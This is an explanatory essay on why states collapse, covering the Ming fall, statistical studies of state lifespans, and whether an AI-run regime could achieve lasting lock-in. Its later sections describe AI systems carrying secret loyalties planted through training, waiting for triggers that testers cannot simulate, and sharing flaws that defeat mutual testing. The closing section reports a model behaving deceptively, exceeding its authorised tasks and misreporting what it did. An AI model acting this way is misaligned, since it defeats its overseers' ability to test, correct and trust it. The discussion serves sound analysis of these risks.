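Changes in the weather could also produce the pattern. If wet and dry spells became longer, building would fluctuate more slowly even in a society that recovered as quickly as before. The larger fluctuations may partly reflect more building, since yearly totals usually vary more in a region where people cut 100 trees a year than in one where they cut ten. Building was generally increasing before each collapse, and removing the trend does not remove this effect, so autocorrelation is better evidence than the size of the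 fluctuations.

Researchers would also need to know how often the same signs appear when no transformation follows. The Pueblo study cannot provide this figure because it covered only the years leading up to known transformations.

The exception was the last transformation, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. The warning signs were erratic, and the climate became much worse from the 1270s. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside factors, including climate and pressure from other groups. *Navigating polycrisis* cites their study as evidence that Pueblo societies were already in decline before the thirteenth-century drought. That claim fits the earlier transformations better than the last one. But the last stretch of data is short, so the lack of clear warning signs does not prove that the society was sound.

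### The fall of the Ming

By 1644, Ming China faced almost every problem that historians have blamed for the fall of empires. Many were partly external and partly internal.

| Problem | How it weakened the state | Outside or internal? |
|---|---|---|
| Drought and cold | Ruined harvests across northern China, above all from about 1637 to 1643 | Outside |
| Epidemics | Killed many people in the north and reached Beijing by 1643 | Outside, though war and hunger made them worse |
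| Shortage of silver | May have made taxes harder to pay | Foreign supply was outside, but the tax system's dependence on silver was internal |
| War taxes | Added to farmers' burdens from 1618 | An internal response to an outside enemy |
| Court factions | Led to purges and sudden changes of policy | Internal |
| Manchu attacks | Took the north-east and drained the treasury | Outside, though the Manchus' first leader had gained from Ming trade and titles |

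The Ming government had struggled for decades to raise enough money. In *Taxation and Governmental Finance in Sixteenth-Century Ming China* (1974), Ray Huang argued that the main problem was an outdated, inflexible tax system, and that taxes were not especially high. In 1629, the court tried to save money by cutting the courier service. Li Zicheng, who later led the main rebel army, reportedly lost his job as a courier. Unpaid soldiers and hungry peasants in the north-west had already begun to rebel.

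The last Ming emperor, Chongzhen, frequently dismissed his ministers and executed several of his commanders. In 1642, his secret peace talks with the Manchus became public. He blamed his minister of war and had him put to death, which made another attempt at peace much harder.

Li's army entered Beijing in April 1644. Many of the city's soldiers had gone months without pay, and they put up little resistance. The Chongzhen emperor hanged himself. Wu Sangui, a Ming general guarding the eastern end of the Great Wall, then joined forces with the Manchus, and they drove Li out. Ming princes continued to resist in the south until 1662, so the date of the dynasty's end depends on whether one counts their governments.

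Historians disagree about how much silver mattered. William Atwell argued in the 1980s that imports from Japan and Spanish America fell sharply around 1640, so farmers who earned copper coins found it harder to get silver for their taxes. In *Fountain of Fortune* (1996), Richard von Glahn replied that imports had not fallen enough to cause a crisis. A shortage of silver should also have made goods cheaper in silver, but grain prices soared. However, a famine can make grain expensive even when money is scarce, so the prices of goods that did not depend on the harvest would be a better test.

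### Would the Ming have survived?

A sound Ming government would probably have survived the drought. The dynasty got through a severe famine in the late 1580s, when earlier reforms had left money in the treasury. Japan's government survived a famine in the early 1640s. After the Ming fell, the Qing ruled China through several more decades of cold weather.

The later drought lasted longer than the one in the 1580s, which weakens the comparison. Timothy Brook, in *The Price of Collapse* (2023), argues that climate pushed grain prices to levels the Ming had never known and played a leading role in the dynasty's fall. If he is right about how severe the shortage was, even well-stocked granaries might have run out. Kenneth Swope's *The Military Collapse of China's Ming Dynasty* (2014) puts more weight on poor leadership and on quarrels between officials and generals, which implies that a better-run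 state could have defeated its enemies. The four-state study by Blanton and colleagues also blames the rulers, but begins with emperors who died decades earlier.

It is harder to judge whether the Ming would have fallen within a generation without the drought. In 1638 the rebels were close to defeat. Government troops had scattered Li's army, and Zhang Xianzhong, the other main rebel leader, had surrendered. A Manchu raid that winter then drew some of the best Ming commanders away. When Li moved into the province of Henan in late 1640, famine brought him huge numbers of recruits. The drought probably turned a nearly defeated rebellion into one that could take the capital.

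Without the drought, the Ming would still have had weak finances and a dangerous enemy in the north-east. But the Manchus had raided northern China several times before 1644 and could not hold it, and they took Beijing only after the rebels had destroyed the government there. Without the drought, the dynasty might well have lasted another generation. On this reading, the fall required both the state's weakness and the drought.

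A historian who thinks the Ming treasury was already beyond repair would treat the drought as a trigger for the dynasty's fall. One who thinks no seventeenth-century government could have fed northern China in 1641 would say the drought was enough by itself. The eruption study by Gao and colleagues doesn't settle which view is right, because the Ming did not fit its general pattern. The drought had also begun several years before Mount Parker in the Philippines erupted in 1641, so the eruption could have made it worse but not started it.

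### Why percentages of blame do not work

Assigning each cause a percentage share of a fall, such as 40 per cent to drought and 60 per cent to decay, has no clear meaning when each cause multiplies the effect of the other.

Suppose a sound state has a 2 per cent chance of falling in a decade of normal weather, that a severe drought triples this risk, and that internal decay multiplies it by five.

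| | Normal weather | Severe drought |
|---|---|---|
| Sound state | 2% | 6% |
| Decayed state | 10% | 30% |

Together, drought and decay raise the risk from 2 to 30 per cent, an increase of 28 percentage points. Drought's share of that increase depends on which cause is counted first, even for the same state and the same drought. If drought is counted first, it adds 4 points and decay adds 24, so drought accounts for 14 per cent of the increase. If decay is counted first, it adds 8 points and drought adds 20, so drought accounts for 71 per cent.

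The order in which decay and drought occurred does not determine how much each contributed to a state's fall. Decay usually starts first, so relying on that order would give drought the larger share here simply because it came later.

Averaging the two results gives drought a share of 43 per cent, while comparing the multipliers on a logarithmic scale gives it 41 per cent. Each method makes the shares add up to 100 per cent by adopting a rule for dividing the joint effect, and no historical evidence could show which rule is correct. Asking for drought's share is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

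Assigning each cause a percentage of the increase in risk would make sense if the effects added up. If drought always raised the risk of collapse by 4 points and decay always raised it by 8, the two together would raise it from 2 to 14 per cent. Drought would account for a third of the increase, regardless of which cause was added first.

Statistics from large samples have the same difficulty. A study might report that drought explains some share of the variation in whether states fall, but that share depends on which states are in the sample. If all of them are decayed, drought accounts for the whole rise in risk from 10 to 30 per cent, whereas if all of them are in a drought, decay accounts for the whole rise from 6 to 30 per cent.

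Historians can instead estimate what would happen if only one cause were removed. In this example, normal weather would cut the decayed state's risk by two-thirds, from 30 to 10 per cent. Repairing the state would cut its risk during the drought by four-fifths, from 30 to 6 per cent. These reductions add up to more than 100 per cent because removing either cause also removes the extra danger the two create together.

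## What the lifespans of states show

If states decay, old ones should be easier to destroy than young ones. Researchers can check this with a list of start and end dates, even if nobody agrees on why any of the states fell.

### How decay changes the hazard rate

In the simple model described earlier, a state ends when a shock of size *S* exceeds its resilience *R*. Suppose that dangerous shocks arrive at an average rate of *λ* a year. The hazard rate, *h*, is here a surviving state's chance of ending in a given year. As long as that chance is small, it is approximately

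*h* = *λ* × P(*S* > *R*)

where P(*S* > *R*) is the chance that a shock exceeds the state's resilience.

If neither the shocks nor the state's resilience changes over time, *h* is constant and a state's risk of ending does not depend on its age. Lifespans then follow an exponential distribution: the share of states that survive for *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and half the states end within 0.693/*h* years. If resilience falls, more of the shocks exceed it, so *h* rises with age.

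In an invented example, a dangerous shock comes every 20 years on average and 5 per cent of these shocks are fatal. The hazard rate is 1/20 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent a year, and the median life is about 277 years. In a second group of states, decay steadily raises the share of fatal shocks from 5 to 20 per cent over 200 years. The hazard rate therefore rises from 0.25 to 1 per cent a year, and the median life is about 137 years. If the decay stops after those 200 years, the chances of surviving each century are as follows.

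| Century of a state's life | Chance of surviving it without decay | Chance of surviving it with decay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 65% |
| Second | 78% | 44% |
| Third | 78% | 37% |
| Fourth | 78% | 37% |

Researchers could not detect the decay from the median alone, because states with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per cent would have a median life of about 139 years, almost the same as that of the decaying states. They have to look at how the chance of surviving changes with age.

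### Two tests that found a constant risk

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) concluded that the lifespans of ancient empires followed an exponential distribution, so an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. Kemp says the study covered 42 empires, but the data table reproduced in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* lists 41. The empires lasted about 220 years on average.

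A constant risk fits the counts from that table. Of the 41 empires, 27 lasted at least one century, 18 at least two, 10 at least three and 6 at least four. So 66 per cent survived their first century, and 67, 56 and 60 per cent of those remaining survived the second, third and fourth. With so few empires, the differences between these percentages mean little. Arbesman accepted that more complicated formulas would fit better, but the exponential distribution needs only one adjustable number.

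However, the durations in the table are not full lifespans. The Byzantine Empire is listed as lasting 350 years from 395, although it fell in 1453. The figures come from surveys by the political scientist Rein Taagepera and start at each empire's "adulthood". *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, a later survey by Taagepera, reports how long states stayed above half their greatest size. If he measured the earlier empires in a similar way, the data leave out their first years, and Arbesman could not have detected a lower risk in those years.

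*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test on 168 empires, using approximate start and end dates. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, close to the median of 207 for an exponential distribution with the same average. A formal comparison with that distribution gave a p-value of 0.71, and researchers usually reject a distribution only when the p-value is below 0.05.

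Ciliberti also estimated each empire's size by counting the modern countries it included. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their largest size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived ones shrank during the last fifth of their lives but were still large at the end. By contrast, the curve that a 2026 preprint fitted to fourteen empires declines smoothly.

He infers that large empires probably fell to rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis. The inference is weak, because an empire can also break up from within while at its largest, as in Lawson and Oak's model of rebellious factions. His measure of size would also miss many losses, since an empire that loses half of a modern country may still count as holding the whole country.

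### Four readings of China's dynasties

Chinese dynasties have unusually reliable dates, but researchers have drawn four different conclusions from them.

Kemp describes a study of 22 dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE that found their lifespans followed a power law, meaning that the share of dynasties surviving to age *t* is proportional to 1/*t*^*a*, where *a* is a fixed number. The hazard rate is then *a*/*t*, so it halves each time a dynasty's age doubles. The study suggested that the cause was self-organised criticality, in which stress builds up until a small event can set off a chain reaction. The usual comparison is with a sandpile, where one more grain may move a few others or start an avalanche.

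In *Bilinear Effect in Complex Systems* (2010), Lam, Bellavia and colleagues ranked 31 main dynasties by how long they lasted. The durations fell along two straight lines that met at 57 years. A longer list of 74, which included local powers and provisional governments, gave the same turning point. They concluded that a dynasty became much safer once it had lasted 57 years.

Their own lines imply that a dynasty's risk of ending drops at 57 years but then rises with age. Beyond 57 years, successive lifespans are about 22 years apart. With 15 dynasties left, that spacing means a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year for each of them. With only five left, the risk is about 0.9 per cent.

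*Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) models the lifespans of dynasties with a Weibull distribution. In this distribution, the hazard rate, or the risk that a dynasty which has survived to age *t* will then end, is proportional to *t*^(*m*−1). The risk rises with age if *m* is above 1, falls if it is below 1 and stays constant if it equals 1. For 31 Chinese dynasties, *m* was 0.999, so the risk was almost exactly constant. For 28 Egyptian dynasties, it was 1.423, so the risk rose by about a third each time a dynasty's age doubled.

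Chen and colleagues then merged the two lists, obtained a value of 1.150 and suggested that dynasties age. But the Chinese dynasties showed no ageing when analysed separately. The team justified the merger by showing that the two lists did not differ significantly in their averages or variances. With about 30 dynasties in each list, such tests can easily miss a real difference.

The fourth conclusion is that Chinese dynasties could not last much longer than 300 years. In Washington State University's account of the research on ageing states, Chi Xu of Nanjing University describes this limit and suggests that ageing may explain it. The three longest-lived dynasties in the list Chen's team used were the Qing at 295 years, the Tang at 289 and the Ming at 276.

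A limit like this could easily be a coincidence. The 31 dynasties lasted 98 years on average. If they had all faced the same constant risk of ending, there would have been almost a one-in-four chance that none would reach 300 years. The limit also depends on how historians divide dynasties. The list counts the Northern and Southern Song separately, at 167 and 152 years, but together they lasted 319. The Western and Eastern Han together lasted more than 400.

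Thirty-one dynasties are too few to show whether a dynasty's risk of ending rises or falls with age. By a standard approximation, the true value of *m* for China could be between about 0.7 and 1.3 because of sampling error alone. If *m* were 0.7, a dynasty's risk would fall by about a fifth when its age doubled, and if *m* were 1.3, it would rise by almost a quarter.

### A rising risk in 324 states

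In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and their colleagues used a much larger sample of 324 premodern states from MOROS, Kemp's database of state lifespans. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the states date from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and the team also analysed 291 societies in the Seshat databank.

In both sets of data, a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed high. The pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China. An adult human's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years.

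The study suggests several reasons why states might become less resilient over two centuries, including environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and institutions that let rulers take wealth from everyone else. These are proposals for further research. A list of lifespans does not measure these processes, so it cannot show which, if any, raised the risk.

MOROS is the largest collection of state lifespans that Kemp knows of. He and a colleague drew on Seshat, three surveys by Taagepera, an encyclopedia of empires and a database of modern wars, then added 22 states from specialist sources. Where scholars disagreed about a date, the pair recorded the lowest and highest credible estimates. The dates follow the usual historical periods, and Kemp warns that historians often do not define what they mean by a state's beginning or end.

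The choice of end date can greatly change a state's measured lifespan. Crusaders captured and partitioned the Byzantine Empire in 1204, and the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. If the empire began in 395, it lasted either 809 or 1,058 years. CSER offers a stricter version of MOROS, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, and advises researchers to test their results on every version.

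### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. In the invented example of decaying states, the share surviving to any age differs by at most about 12 percentage points from the share under a constant risk with the same average lifespan. With 41 empires, the margin of error for such a share is around 15 points, so Arbesman could easily have missed a rise in risk this large. With 168, the margin is about 7 or 8 points, so Ciliberti would probably have noticed it, which makes his result stronger evidence against ageing.

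The studies also differ in which states they include and how they count them. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state that lasted more than a thousand years, but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. His longest-lived cases include Venice and Elam, an ancient state in what is now Iran that he says lasted about 2,000 years. Kemp left both out of MOROS, along with 28 others, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Including more long-lived states makes old states appear less likely to fall.

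Results can also differ for units larger than states. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* argues that most civilisations survive until old age and then die out. This could be true even if states do not age, since a civilisation can outlive many of the states within it.

Missing short-lived states could also make the risk appear to rise. Kemp required a state to have institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma. This is a reasonable test of statehood, but it may exclude kingdoms that fell apart when their founder died. Other databases make similar choices. *Cliopatria*, a database of political boundaries, found that most large states lasted only a few centuries whatever their size, but its comparison left out any that lasted less than 50 years.

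Suppose 1,000 states all face a constant risk of ending of 0.5 per cent a year. About 221 end within 50 years. If half of those are missing from the database, only about 12 per cent of the recorded states will appear to end in their first 50 years, compared with 22 per cent of the survivors in each later 50-year period. The risk will seem to rise although no state has become weaker. Missing states are a less convincing explanation for a rise that continues for two centuries, because historians are unlikely to overlook many states that lasted 100 or 150 years.

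The results of Scheffer's team are moderately good evidence that young states had an advantage, because they come from a large sample and hold in two databases. The databases are not fully independent, though, since MOROS drew partly on Seshat. Ciliberti also found no such advantage in a different list of well over a hundred empires, which is a reason for caution.

### What a rising risk could mean

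Even if the risk of ending did rise with age, states did not necessarily become less resilient. Lifespans show only this risk, called the hazard rate, which depends on how often shocks arrive and how large they are as well as on resilience. An old state may have grown rich enough to attract more invaders, or its neighbours may have learned its military methods, as Rome's did.

Research on businesses separates these possibilities. *The mortality of companies* describes two liabilities that make older firms more likely to fail. In the "liability of senescence", a firm accumulates rules and outdated relationships that make it slow to change. In the "liability of obsolescence", a firm gets better at what it does, but the world changes and exposes it to new kinds of shock. Only senescence is decay in the ordinary sense. A state with an excellent cavalry might face obsolescence when its enemies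 acquire guns.

If the risk of coups and revolts rose with a state's age but the risk of conquest did not, internal decay would be the more likely explanation. MOROS does not yet record what ended each state, so this comparison is not possible. Even if it were, it would not be conclusive, because a state weakened by its own elites may fall to an invader.

MOROS includes changes of dynasty as well as the collapse of whole societies. A ruling family may become more vulnerable as it produces rival branches or runs out of capable heirs, while the administration beneath it works as well as before. If such cases account for much of the rise, the study measures the ageing of ruling houses more than that of states.

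A constant risk is just as ambiguous. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for more than two thousand years, and that half ended within ten years. The emperors aged, but the dangers of a new reign may have roughly balanced the later dangers of illness and old age. In the same way, an empire could become better established while its finances got worse, leaving its overall risk unchanged.

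### Whether decay is inevitable

Every ancient empire has ended, but this is not evidence that every empire decays, because even a sound state will eventually meet a shock that it cannot survive. In the invented example, states with a constant 0.25 per cent risk of falling each year never become weaker, yet only about 8 per cent of them survive for 1,000 years.

The levelling off of risk after two centuries counts against the idea that each state grows steadily weaker until it falls, because the risk should then keep rising. Some states may have stopped decaying or recovered through reform. Tim Lenton, who co-wrote the study on ageing states, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

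Another possible explanation comes from the study of human deaths. Demographers call a person's risk of dying relative to that of other people "frailty", and *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of medieval London, notes that hidden differences in frailty affect the pattern of deaths in a population. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are an unusually robust group. The same would happen with states if they differed in frailty.

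Suppose that half of all new states are weak and half are strong, and that each state's risk rises steadily throughout its life. The numbers below are again invented.

| Age of state | Yearly risk for a weak state | Yearly risk for a strong state | Average risk among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.62% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.71% |
| 300 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.76% |

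The average risk rises steeply at first and then hardly changes between the ages of 200 and 300, even though each state's own risk increases by 40 per cent over that century. This is because most of the remaining weak states fall during that time, which reduces their share of the survivors from 14 per cent to less than 3 per cent. In this example the average starts rising again later, but the rise is hard to detect because few states are left by then.

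Real states probably did differ in this way. According to the summary of the ageing study, the levelling off allowed some states to "persist for millennia". If every state over 200 years old had faced the same 1 per cent risk of ending each year, its chance of surviving another thousand years would have been about 1 in 22,000, or about 1 in 150 if the risk was 0.5 per cent. So states that lasted for millennia were probably much safer than most, unless the usual risk was very low.

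The levelling off is also harder to measure than the rise before it, because few states lasted long enough to show it. If 324 states followed the earlier example of decay, about 93 would reach the age of 200, 34 would reach 300 and 13 would reach 400. A few uncertain dates could therefore change the estimated risk for the oldest states.

Lifespans therefore do not show whether decay is inevitable or whether any state escaped it. To find out, researchers would have to track the strength of individual states over time, as they did when they measured slowing recovery in Pueblo societies. If old states recovered from shocks as quickly as they had when young, that would be much better evidence than lifespans that decay can stop.

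## Which internal causes of collapse an AI-run regime could remove

Every state in history has depended on people, who grow old, compete for posts and sometimes change sides. Much of what historians call internal decay comes from this dependence. An AI-run regime is a government in which AI systems rather than people do the essential work, including administration and coercion. No such government exists, but some researchers argue that one could last far longer than any past empire.

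### Three premises about lasting rule

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would enable people to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. The paper assumes that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The result would be lock-in, where important features of society become very unlikely to change for a very long time.

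The argument has three premises:

1. The regime can store its goals without loss.
2. It can build AI systems that reliably pursue those goals, and go on doing so.
3. It does not need human officials, soldiers or workers.

Written laws and scriptures record their writers' wishes only roughly, so later readers argue about how to apply them. A regime with AGI could instead store a whole artificial mind that had learned the goal in detail, and consult it in hard cases. Keeping several copies protects the stored information. If five copies of a record each have an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, and the regime accepts whatever most copies agree on, the chance of an error there falls to about 1 in 100,000. Repeating each step of a computation on separate hardware gives similar protection, and the repetition needed per step grows slowly with the length of the computation.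 A computation of a trillion trillion steps needs only about twice as much repetition per step as one of a trillion.

The second premise is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Human servants also want status, comfort and survival, but engineers might build AI systems without such competing desires. They could test a system in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its intentions from its internal computations. Alignment would also be easier for a regime that already dominated the world than for today's AI companies, because the regime could use AI of roughly human ability, ban competing systems, and test for as long as it liked.

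If AI systems command the troops, generate the electricity and gather the intelligence, nobody can bring the regime down by refusing to work for it.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such a regime is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They are confident that goals could be stored and that a dominant regime could hold off its opponents. They are less sure that an AI system's goals would stay the same, because they cannot identify and rule out every way those goals might change. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, but describes the calculation as highly simplified.

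### Succession

An AI-run regime would have no succession problem if the AI systems held final authority, since software does not age and backups can replace a damaged copy. If a human ruler kept control, the problem would remain unless medicine stopped people from ageing.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts (*The totalitarian threat*, 2008; Econlib post, 2005). After Stalin died, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

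According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Caplan gives an 80 per cent chance that a Stalin who never aged would still be ruling Russia. Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how much age adds to a ruler's risk of losing power, then modelled a world without ageing. In that model, authoritarian rulers lasted on average only four years longer than the roughly 12 years in the real data. He says that few dictators die of natural causes and most are removed by the people around them.

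The two estimates are far apart. An average rule of 16 years implies a risk of about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, an ageless Stalin would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting from 1953 to 2018. Caplan's estimate of 80 per cent implies a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year. Stalin had killed most of his rivals, so he was probably safer than the average dictator, but nearly twenty times safer is a lot to assume. But even if the average rule grew by only four years, a few rulers could still last for centuries.

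Caplan's examples are also better evidence about policy than about collapse. *When Dictators Die*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to a change of regime. The Soviet Union, for example, lasted 38 years after Stalin's death.

Sandberg's finding suggests that ending ageing would do little for a dictator who still depended on human associates. But if those associates are the main danger, a regime that replaced them with AI systems would gain much more than the four years it would gain from ending ageing.

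### Soldiers, elites and solidarity

An AI-run regime would remove the threat of disloyal armies more completely than any other internal cause of collapse, if the alignment premise holds. Roman emperors depended on guards who sometimes killed them. Aligned AI soldiers would have no general of their own to put on the throne and would not need a bonus from each new ruler.

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rebellion. In the first, the regime's own supporters launch a coup or stand aside while others launch one. A regime with no human supporters could not fall this way. In the second, rebels win even though the army stays loyal. A dominant regime could prevent this by watching the population closely enough, and they estimate the possible cost. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person constantly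 would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between about $300 and $15,000 per person a year. These figures are rough because estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain.

Competition among elites would weaken but not disappear. According to structural-demographic theory, instability arises partly because too many candidates compete for too few posts, and a regime run by machines would have few posts to offer. Some ambitious people would still want control of the machines.

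Hardship among ordinary people might get worse but threaten the rulers less. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that elites have always depended on ordinary people as workers and soldiers. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or support people who lost their jobs.

AI soldiers would not need asabiyya, the solidarity that Ibn Khaldun thought ruling dynasties lose. The human founders would still need it, at least until the regime was secure, because they would have to trust each other.

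AI subordinates might also free rulers from a choice between loyalty and competence. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and makes worse decisions. AI systems could in principle be both loyal and competent. But in this model, disasters also happen because better-informed subordinates cannot stop the dictator's plans, and a perfectly obedient AI system would not stop them either.

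### The cost of rule

An AI-run regime would face a different kind of fiscal strain. It would have no salaries or pensions to pay, but it would need power stations, chip factories and constant repairs. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to make societies extremely rich. Carvalho describes a less likely scenario in which the economy shrinks dramatically as machines replace people. A regime that did not depend on taxing wages might survive even such a contraction.

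The safeguards that keep the regime loyal would also use a lot of computing power. If five copies of a system do every task and two supervisors check the result, each task takes seven times as much computing power. Every newly discovered failure might lead to another layer of checks, so that the regime uses more and more resources for smaller and smaller returns, as Tainter described in human societies. A regime with no serious competitors could sustain a good deal of this waste.

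### Goals that change with learning

Exact copying protects a stored goal, but AI systems also have to learn if they are to govern well. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else people know, so new experiences can change them. If AI systems are similar, learning could change their goals even if every copy is exact. The meaning of a goal can also shift. A system ordered to preserve democracy would have to decide what counts as democracy in a society the regime's founders never imagined.

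*AGI and Lock-in* suggests often resetting AI systems to a state engineers have already tested. Where a task requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced one and block any catastrophic action. For the most important decisions, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions. If they strongly rejected an experienced system's recommendation, the regime would treat this as a warning that that system's goals had changed.

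Resetting an AI system to a tested state would probably work well for routine tasks. A system that assesses taxes, for example, could be reset every morning. Resets would work less well in a military campaign or a research programme, because they would erase the experience that makes the system useful. A fresh copy also has to learn the relevant facts before it can judge a decision, and if those facts changed the first system's goals, they may change the copy's too.

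Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the experienced system may have learned something true. The paper accepts that some cases would remain unclear. It says a cautious regime could then choose a safe but inferior option, avoid the troublesome information in future, or even halt all research in philosophy and technology. Such caution would probably keep the goals stable, but it would also leave the regime less able to deal with new dangers.

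### Copies that fail together

Voting among copies of a system corrects errors only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose each copy misjudges a certain kind of decision 10 per cent of the time, and the regime follows the majority. The table compares copies whose errors are all independent with copies that share a tenth of their errors, and so all get the same 1 per cent of decisions wrong.

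| Copies voting | Wrong decisions if all errors are independent | Wrong decisions if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 101 | Practically none | 1.0% |

Adding copies beyond about eleven does nothing about the errors they share. Finnveden and colleagues propose voting only as a safeguard against changes that are effectively random, and they want the copies to have slightly different backgrounds. But copies with the same design and training would probably still have many weaknesses in common. Even different models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests.

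Human armies are less uniform than AI armies, which makes them harder to control but also harder to subvert all at once. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to persuade his officers one by one, while an attacker who found a flaw in an AI army might turn every unit against the regime within hours. The paper names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, because a single hack could do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

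The regime could use systems with different designs so that they shared fewer flaws, but they might also interpret the regime's goals differently. The more independent they were, the more they would resemble the rival factions that the regime was supposed to avoid.

Mutual testing has a similar limit. The paper argues that testers as capable as the system they test would notice any clue that might reveal the test, and would recognise a harmful action. That is a good reason to expect them to catch individual systems that have gone wrong, but testers that share a system's hidden flaw may approve the behaviour they were meant to catch.

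Testers also cannot simulate every situation. A disloyal system could wait for a signal they cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The proposed answer is to supervise a system closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, and to inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. The case for mutual testing therefore depends heavily on whether researchers learn to read those computations reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is more likely than not for a regime willing to pay for it, but they cannot yet point to a method that works on a whole system.

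### Whether software rots

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal software would keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. In his view, software can last forever but "consistently rots".

Hanson uses "rot" to mean a loss of flexibility, and *Will World Government Rot?* describes how it happens. As software ages, programmers add features and adapt it to new hardware, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each further change then takes more work, until the owners discard the program and write a new one. Legal systems also grow more tangled, although reformers such as the emperor Justinian have occasionally simplified them. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, even though their risk of dying does not seem to rise with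 age.

In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson notes one clear exception to decay. Some species that can live in many environments have kept their ability to adapt over very long periods, even though their members age and die. He suspects that evolution has no easy way to prevent rot and that preventing it in these species required large sacrifices.

Resets answer part of this objection, because a regime can always go back to the original program, and a program that nobody changes does not become more tangled. But an unchanged program gradually stops fitting its surroundings, so it may become obsolete without decaying. A regime that ruled the whole world could slow this by preventing change in those surroundings, but it would have no competitors to show it what was going wrong.

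The examples of rot all come from systems that people maintained with limited time and money. AGI might be able to rewrite a large program from scratch whenever it became too tangled, which few human organisations have the resources to do. But each rewrite would have to reproduce the regime's goals in a new system, so the regime would have to solve the alignment problem again every time. Hanson's objection is therefore good reason to doubt that long-term stability would be easy, but weaker reason to think it impossible.

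### The people who give the orders

An aligned AI army obeys someone, or rules that someone wrote. Carvalho argues that those debating how to control AI have neglected the question of who controls its controllers.

The political scientist Milan Svolik describes two conflicts that every dictatorship has to resolve, one with the population and one among the elites who share power. AI systems could help a ruling group win the first, but they might make the second more dangerous. Plotters in a traditional coup need soldiers, and they risk betrayal each time they recruit one. If ten people jointly controlled the AI systems that run a regime's army, a single member who gained control of the command system would have the whole army at once, and the other nine would have no troops to call on.

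*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone with access to the training process could give the systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could also gain exclusive use of the most powerful AI. A secret loyalty shared by every copy of a system would be especially hard to find by having the copies test each other.

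*AGI and Lock-in* describes a way to end such struggles. Rival groups could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it against all of them. No group could then gain by breaking the agreement. But each group would need to be sure that no other group had tampered with the systems, and all of them would have to give up the power to change the agreement later.

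A regime could let people change its goals only by an agreed procedure, such as a vote. That would keep some ability to correct mistakes, but factions would compete to control the procedure. So elite conflict would end only if the human elite gave up its power for good, which few ruling groups have done willingly.

### How reliable AI systems were in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that the alignment premise does not yet hold. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always report accurately what it had done.

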